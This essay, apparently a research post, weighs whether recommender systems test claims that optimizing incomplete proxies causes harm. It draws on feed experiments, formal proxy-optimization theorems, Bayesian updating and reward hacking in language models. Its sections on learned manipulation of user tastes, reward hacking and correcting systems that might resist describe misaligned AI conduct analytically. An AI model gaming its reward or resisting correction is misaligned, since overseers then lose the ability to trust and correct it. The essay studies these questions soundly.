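Liu and colleagues tested whether a single sitting of recommended videos could change people's opinions. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of these, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more from sets of four recommendations. For some participants, two videos in each set shared the political slant of the last one they had watched, and for others, three did. The average participant watched for 23 minutes.

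The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos in what liberals watched rose by 6 percentage points, and the share in what conservatives watched fell by 12. The recommendations also changed viewing time in two groups of moderates, by 7.3 minutes in one direction and 4.9 in the other. Policy opinions hardly changed. In one of the minimum-wage experiments, conservatives and some moderates became more conservative, by 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the other effects on policy opinions were too small to distinguish from zero.

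The videos themselves could persuade people. For moderates, starting with a liberal rather than a conservative video had effects two or three times as large as the smallest that the experiments could reliably detect. Raising the share of recommendations that matched the current video's politics from half to three quarters had little effect. In the remaining experiment, people watched assigned sequences that became steadily more extreme, again with no substantial effect. The experiments don't rule out effects from years of viewing, or on a small group of susceptible people.

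The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues better shows the effects of longer exposure. Its five rankings together reduced a measure of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as it has grown in the United States over two and a half years. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

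An effect this small could be due to chance, since the researchers tested ten main outcomes and this one barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. But all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, and an earlier ten-day experiment on X had narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points. Six months didn't produce a larger effect than ten days. The experiments changed feeds in different ways, so they are only loosely comparable, but there is no sign here that the effects of ranking keep growing.

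Ranking can also change what people believe about one another. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. A feed ranked by engagement increased political content and moral outrage, and made people worse at judging what others on the network considered normal. A redesigned version avoided much of these effects by reducing the influence of the most politically extreme users. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, the redesign didn't remove controversial content or select for a range of political views.

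These results don't rule out slow change. If a feed moved people by 0.002 standard deviations a week, the total after three months would be 0.026, which most of these experiments would miss. After five years, it would be about half a standard deviation if the changes kept adding up. Some attitudes may take that long to shift. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, which covers the X experiment, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than party identity, which may take much longer than several weeks to change.

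Russell's mechanism works through users' tastes in what to read, which aren't the same as their opinions about Ukraine. The best evidence on tastes is again the accounts that X users chose to follow. When a user follows a conservative activist for the first time, her behavior has changed, but the follow, like a click, could mean either that her tastes changed or that she found something she would always have liked. None of these experiments measured tastes in a way that could distinguish the two.

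### Whether the ranking sought these effects

The X experiment is evidence that feeds can change what people think, which weakens one objection to Russell's claim, but it gives little support to the claim itself. Milli and colleagues note that in April 2023, a few months before the experiment, Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. A system like that can promote persuasive activists simply because people engage with their posts. This simpler explanation, from the Effective Altruism Forum, is enough to account for the experiment's results.

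Opinions moved in one direction, mostly on one side, and hostility between parties didn't change. This doesn't fit Russell's prediction either. If the software had learned to push people towards whichever extreme was nearer, Democrats should have moved left and Republicans right. The pattern could be a result of what was popular on X in 2023, or of what its owner preferred.

The Bluesky experiment supports the same conclusion. Brady's team ran its own engagement-ranked feed for eight weeks, so the software had little chance to learn a long-term strategy. The feed still amplified outrage and distorted users' perceptions of one another.

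Russell's mechanism also faces the problem that opinions move little even when someone tries to move them. Stray and colleagues chose rankings that they expected to reduce polarization, applied them for months, and got an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations. A recommender would have to find such an effect on its own from noisy engagement records, and the effect would have to raise engagement by a detectable amount. Tastes may be easier to change than political hostility, and the effect might be larger if the experiment had also changed what participants saw on their phones and what their friends saw. Even so, the result supports Zach Freitas-Groff's view that an algorithm would have difficulty detecting any gain from changing people.

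If Russell's claim is right, users should become easier to predict. Researchers could check this more specific consequence, but none of these experiments measured it. A chronological feed is also the wrong comparison for testing it, because switching to one removes both the accidental effects of ranking and any effects the software has learned to produce.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

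A better design would compare recommenders that differ only in their training objective. A platform could train three on the same logs, with the same candidates and the same reward for each action. A myopic recommender would count only the immediate response to each item. A long-horizon one would also count the user's engagement over the following months. A fixed-taste one would count the same months but calculate later engagement as if the user's tastes had not changed since the start.

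In the earlier example, the long-horizon recommender shows the conspiracy series. The fixed-taste recommender shows the cooking video because it treats the user's chance of clicking on later episodes as fixed at 0.20, and so predicts no benefit from changing her tastes. It can still learn other ways to keep her coming back, such as avoiding repetition. If tastes changed more under the long-horizon recommender, it would therefore be hard to attribute the difference to people using the app more.

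The platform would assign users to the three at random for a year or so. Every few weeks it would show everyone some items chosen at random from the same pool, so that differences in their clicks reflected the users and not the ranking. The results would look different under the two explanations:

| Measurement | Side effect | Learned manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in tastes | Similar under the long-horizon and fixed-taste recommenders | Larger under the long-horizon recommender |
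| Immediate clicks on items that change tastes | No sacrifice | The long-horizon recommender gives up some clicks |
| Predictability of clicks on the random items | Similar under both | Higher under the long-horizon recommender |

If the myopic recommender changed tastes as much as the long-horizon one, that too would suggest a side effect.

The main difficulty is knowing users' initial tastes. If the platform's model missed things a user would have enjoyed but hadn't yet found, the comparison would count helping her find them as manipulation. Letting people sample unfamiliar topics before the experiment would reduce this problem. The platform would also deliberately train a recommender that might manipulate its users, so it would need their informed consent and probably a limit on the topics involved.

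It would also need nearly 18,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, by a standard rule of thumb. A large platform could easily manage that. Outsiders could try a small version with Bluesky's custom feeds, but a test with 2,000 people split into three groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.15 standard deviations or more, which is larger than any of the shifts in opinion on X.

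## Whether recommenders can test claims about strong optimization

No company has published an experiment like that one, but people already cite recommenders as evidence about much stronger AI systems. Whether recommenders are useful evidence depends on exactly what follows from the claim that strong optimization of an incomplete objective ends in serious harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes that claim precise and uses a content recommender as its worked example.

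### What the model proves

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Each attribute has a lower bound, and utility, U, increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also increases with every attribute. The designer gives the software a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the software keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

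Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the software could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process wouldn't have converged.

Such a state isn't necessarily bad, but the second theorem gives a condition under which it is. For every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must form a compact set, which loosely means that going too far in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition if, as each attribute grows, further increases add less utility relative to what they add to C(s). Optimizing any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far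 enough.

The recommender in their example has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the software raises the first two attributes together while the others fall together:

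| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises until the proxy reaches 10, then falls. With these starting values, people end up worse off than they began only once the proxy is within about 1% of its maximum. A feed that started with all four attributes at 5 would get worse immediately. The loss also stops at 14.14, because pushing diversity below zero would free no resources under this constraint.

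### How well a ranking stack fits the assumptions

The assumption that the proxy leaves something out fits recommenders well. X's value formula covers many kinds of action, but it doesn't include whether a user will be glad she read a post or how the post affects a community. Negative weights and integrity demotions account for some of this, so part of the problem is how much weight each factor gets.

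Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that include every attribute people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. Suppose people value 2a + b, the software maximizes a + 2b, and a² + b² can't exceed 100. The best feasible state is worth 22.4 to people, but the software reaches one worth 17.9, a loss of 20%. A more lopsided proxy could push a to zero, producing a state worth only 10 to people. Call a state efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that some such proxy can reduce utility to a given level exactly when some efficient state has utility that low. They prove that these proxies exist but don't address how likely a company is to choose one.

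It is less clear that a feed faces trade-offs as strict as the model's. Posts compete because a screen has limited room and a user has limited time. But the software can only choose among posts that people have written, so it cannot adjust each attribute separately. An interesting post may raise both engagement and satisfaction. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos eventually increased watch time, which suggests that the feed had room to improve in more than one way at once. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, complained in the published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work".

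In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth found a problem with the lower bounds. In one example, utility is x + y, a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. Software that maximizes x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. That is a clear loss from a start at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a slight gain from (2, 2), where it is 4. The second theorem applies to both cases because it covers only what would happen if y could fall much further. Something similar may protect people from a bad feed, because they can close the app and most of what they care about lies outside it.

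Neth suggests a different condition, which is easier to check. At least one attribute missing from the proxy must be above its minimum today, and any feasible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than today's. This seems plausible for feeds, since most people would probably rather keep their current feed than get one with no variety. If the condition holds, a recommender that maximized its proxy completely would do harm.

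Production recommenders are far from maximizing their proxies. A ranking model puts its highest-scoring candidate first, but the company's wider objective seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. Facebook stopped counting angry reactions without losing activity, and outside researchers increased the time people spent on X by reordering its feed for other purposes. In the table above, stopping well short of the maximum makes the difference between a utility of 20 and one of 14.

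The proxy in the model is also fixed, but X has reportedly changed its weight on "not interested" four times since August. Another NeurIPS referee objected that the setup assumes an AI that can perform arbitrary tasks, which no system could do in 2020. That objection is weaker now for AI in general, but it still applies to ranking software, which can only arrange a page.

### Recommenders as a strong test

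Nobody in this dispute seems to have made the full argument that recommenders refute the claim, but it is easy to construct. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon supply the first premise, that recommenders are very powerful optimizers, though they don't find it reassuring. For well over a decade, large platforms have pursued objectives that everyone knows are incomplete, with billions of users and tens of thousands of experiments a year. The theorem doesn't require the optimizer to plan or to understand people, so if incomplete objectives lead to disaster, one should have happened by now.

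A defender of this position could add that recommenders' objectives contain far too little information to be safe in the hands of a strong optimizer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a minimum, in bits, for how much an objective must reveal about what its designer wants:

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

Here v is the lowest acceptable result on a scale up to 1, and ε is slightly more than the result a highly capable agent would achieve by pursuing an unrelated objective. The term p is the chance that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for, averaged over the environments it might face. If v is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. About twenty hand-set weights, at perhaps ten bits each, contain a few hundred bits. The labels that train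 a platform's spam and abuse classifiers add more, but they cover a narrow range of harms.

The 2.3 million figure depends on guesses and on the unrealistic assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the minimum would still be very large. If recommenders were strong optimizers in their sense, the claim would therefore clearly predict disaster, and the absence of disaster would be strong evidence against it. However, the evidence that recommenders are strong optimizers is weak. Companies' large user bases and many experiments show that they put a lot of effort into optimization, but the measured gains have mostly been small.

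### Recommenders as too weak to count

Rohin Shah comes closest to holding that recommenders provide no evidence for or against claims about strong optimization. He thinks they don't deliberately plan in new situations. If such planning is what makes a misaligned AI dangerous, a system that can't do it can't be used to test claims about that danger.

Marklund and colleagues support this view mathematically. Under the conditions they assume, simple or random behavior is safe, and catastrophe results from extraordinary competence. They compare an untrained robot, which will probably fall over and lie there whatever its objective, with a superintelligent one that would rearrange the world to score well on the same objective. They also note that most known cases of software exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and that designers could usually fix the objective afterwards.

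An example from Cross and colleagues shows how a serious flaw can go unnoticed. An agent controls two railroad switches, which gives four possible settings. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The agent's values match theirs for the first three, but it values the crash at 1. Suppose it chooses each setting x with probability proportional to e^(k·g(x)), where g is the agent's value for that setting and k is its optimizing power:

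| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 |

At k = 1, the flawed objective leaves people almost no worse off on average than choosing at random. Someone who looked only at that average might conclude that the objective was fine.

This position fits the engineering evidence best, but "too weak" is a matter of degree. A recommender might be too weak to cause a catastrophe but strong enough to cause some of the harm that the model predicts before one.

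### Recommenders as a low dose

A third possibility is that recommenders have the same effects as a stronger optimizer, but to a lesser degree. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat them roughly this way, calling content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of harm from misaligned objectives. In their model, outcomes improve at first and then worsen as optimization continues. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information can improve on the status quo if the designer limits the agent's capabilities enough.

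Early benefits have long been part of the argument for AI risk. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes an advanced AI whose only goal is to maximize a company's revenue. Such an AI might serve the company well for a time before it gained enough influence to harm society. On this view, it is unsurprising that feeds have been popular and profitable for a decade, or that they sometimes conflict mildly with what users want, as with political tweets on Twitter.

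People who reject the claim would also expect a feed that is useful on the whole and annoying in places, since anyone who thinks of clicks as an imperfect measure of value would predict that. The claim differs in predicting a turning point, after which further optimization of the same proxy makes people worse off.

Suppose a post's predicted engagement is p standard deviations above average, and consider two invented formulas for how glad the user is to have seen it:

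0.13p or 0.3p − 0.05p²

The best of 1,500 candidates has a p of about 3.4, and both formulas give it a value of 0.44. The best of 500 million has a p of about 6. The first formula gives it a value of 0.78, and the second gives it zero, which makes it no better for the user than an average post. Because observing today's feed can't show which formula is right, a platform would have to vary how thoroughly it searches or how accurately it predicts, keep the weights fixed, and ask users about the results each time.

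Theory alone doesn't settle the matter either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target doesn't guarantee that maximizing the proxy will maximize the target. But this doesn't mean that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimization always makes things worse.

Researchers who train language models can vary the strength of optimization more easily, because they control how long a model trains against a given reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a usual pattern in which outputs that score well on the proxy really are better early in training. Strong optimization then moves the model towards unusual outputs that the evaluator rarely saw in its own training, where superficial features can earn a high score. JD.com's generator had a similar problem. This is good evidence that some systems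 have a turning point after which more optimization makes outputs worse. Worse answers are much less serious than a catastrophe, though, and a feed that can only choose among existing posts has fewer unusual outputs to find.

### Recommenders as systems that people correct

In 2019, Yann LeCun offered the reassurance that people can correct a bad objective once its effects show. If the company is the real optimizer, its staff are part of the system, and a ranker won't keep optimizing for a bad objective indefinitely.

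Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this. They define each attribute's sensitivity as the utility a small increase adds, divided by the resources it uses. If the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes and the software wastes no resources, small improvements in the proxy also improve utility. Designers can keep utility rising by choosing a new proxy before the world has changed too much.

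This works only if people act faster than the software. In the example with four attributes, revenue and engagement quality are the most sensitive at the start, so the original proxy is good. Suppose each of them rises by one point a month. Utility peaks at 20 after four months, and staff who review the feed monthly can stop there. Staff who review it every six months won't look until utility has fallen back to 16, and they may conclude that nothing has happened.

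Platforms have corrected some problems quickly and others slowly. X can change a weight within weeks, but Facebook took about three years to stop counting angry reactions. The delay matters less if the harm is mild and reversible, but it would matter a great deal if people's tastes had changed in the meantime and they no longer minded the harm.

Correction also requires someone to know what is going wrong. A NeurIPS referee pointed out that a designer would need the true utility function to work out which attributes are most sensitive, and that a designer who had it could simply optimize it. Neth proposes the less demanding rule of optimizing the best available proxy, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and looking for a better proxy. Facebook's treatment of the angry reaction resembles this. But typical A/B tests seldom detect effects on well-being or polarization, so staff may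 not notice when to stop.

Treating the company as the optimizer raises another problem. Staff who adjust the ranking to improve retention are then part of the optimizer, so they aren't correcting it. Meta introduced demotions when it wanted them and later ended most of them. Correcting the company falls to users, journalists, courts and regulators. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI alignment with contracts, which people often leave incomplete because they expect a third party, such as a court, to fill the gaps later with better information. Outside bodies can fill gaps for recommenders too, but they have much less information than the company.

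Shah argues that public pressure could have forced companies to make past changes whether or not the problem was serious or the new version was any better. The changes therefore don't prove the companies' critics right, as critics sometimes claim. By the same reasoning, they don't show that people averted a disaster.

Human correction is still plausibly one reason recommenders haven't done more damage, and it gives LeCun's argument some force for other AI systems that people can monitor and change in time. The proof requires that the software not hinder anyone from changing its objective. A ranking model meets that requirement automatically, so the history of recommenders doesn't test whether people could correct a system that could resist.

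### How far belief should move

An example with invented numbers shows how much the strength of recommenders matters. Suppose someone gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, then learns that recommenders have caused no disaster. (Stuart Russell would dispute that, because of the harms he attributes to them, but the field experiments found nothing on that scale.) If a is the probability of no disaster when the claim is true and b is the probability when it is false, Bayes' rule gives the claim a new probability of a/(a + b).

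| Recommenders are | a (claim true) | b (claim false) | New belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.90 | 18% |
| Weak | 0.85 | 0.90 | 49% |
| Strong with probability 20% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 44% |

The value of b is below 1 because a recommender could cause a disaster for some other reason. In the last row, a is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.72.

The lack of a disaster is strong evidence against the claim that strong optimization leads to disaster if recommenders are strong optimizers, but almost no evidence if they are weak ones. For someone unsure which they are, belief in the claim would fall as low as one third only if the probability that recommenders are strong were about 62%. That probability is hard to defend because most recommenders optimize over short horizons.

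The evidence is even weaker if people can correct the recommender. Suppose staff would probably catch the problem in time, so that the probability of no disaster is 0.6 instead of 0.2 when the recommender is strong and the claim is true. Belief in the claim then falls to 40% if recommenders are certainly strong, and to 47% if there is a 20% chance that they are strong.

The results depend on the numbers chosen, and nobody has a principled way to choose them. But the ordering is fairly robust. Someone who thinks recommenders are probably weak should lower their belief in the claim a little, and someone who is certain they are weak should hardly change it.

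### Could anything count against the claim?

One objection is that whenever an optimizer doesn't cause a disaster, a believer can reply that it was too weak to be a counterexample. If causing a disaster is the only sign of a strong optimizer, the claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything.

Defenders of the claim can reasonably answer that recommenders are too weak to test it. The evidence for this weakness comes from loss functions that ignore later behavior, rewards that stop after a session, and live tests with gains of a fraction of a percent, all of which anyone could have examined before asking whether recommenders had done any harm. The claim has also always been about strong optimizers, so its defenders didn't add that condition to explain away the lack of a disaster.

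The lack of a disaster is some evidence that recommenders are weak optimizers. With the numbers above, it lowers the probability that they are strong from 20% to about 14%. Someone who believes that strong optimization is dangerous, and who becomes certain from the same observation that recommenders are weak, is interpreting the evidence to fit that belief.

The objection does more damage to the theory than to this reply, because none of the formal results includes a threshold. Neth points out that the theorems about missing attributes describe the long run and give no rate of convergence. Cross and colleagues define catastrophe in the limit of infinite optimizing power. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a suitable proxy has some safe level of optimization, but doesn't show how to find it. These results are all compatible with a turning point just beyond today's recommenders, or with one so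 distant that no system will ever reach it.

A believer could fix this by naming a system and a harm in advance. For example, they might specify a recommender that trains on engagement over several months, can choose a different sequence of videos for each user, and keeps the same objective for a year. They might then predict that its users will end the year less satisfied with how they spend their time than users of a chronological feed. If the two groups were equally satisfied, the believer would have to lower their estimate or explain which part of the specification was wrong. A skeptic should also say beforehand what result would change their mind.

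Such a test would still provide little evidence about catastrophe, because the harm in it is mild. But the claim about catastrophe depends partly on the idea that harm grows with the strength of the optimizer, and researchers can test that idea at safe levels of optimization.

### Reassurance and warning

Another objection is that it is inconsistent to treat recommenders as too weak to be reassuring about strong optimizers but still cite them as a warning. Russell is open to this criticism because he has called recommenders very simple and also used them as a warning.

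Harm from a weak optimizer would be stronger evidence than the absence of harm. If a small dose of a drug makes people ill, a large one will probably be worse, but a harmless small dose doesn't show that a large one is safe. The same asymmetry appears in the invented numbers. If recommenders are certainly weak, the probability of a disaster is 0.15 if the claim is true and 0.10 if it is false. A disaster would therefore have raised belief in the claim from 50% to 60%, whereas the lack of one lowers it only to 49%. It is consistent, then, to say that recommenders provide almost no reassurance but could have provided a warning.

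If a disaster would be evidence for the claim, the lack of one has to be evidence against it. With a starting belief of 50% and a 20% chance that recommenders are strong, a disaster would have raised belief in the claim to 74%. The beliefs after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result was, have to average 50%, so the lack of a disaster lowers belief to 44%.

But the harm from recommenders supports the warning about strong optimization only if the optimization caused it, and not just the platforms' reach or the posts that users write. The harm would also have to increase as the optimizer gets stronger, and YouTube's longer-term results on tabloid-style videos suggest the opposite.

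Recommenders do support a more modest warning about how companies behave when a flawed proxy is profitable. Companies gave software an objective they knew was incomplete, applied it to billions of people, and sometimes took years to fix problems their own researchers had found. This evidence doesn't depend on whether the software was a strong optimizer.
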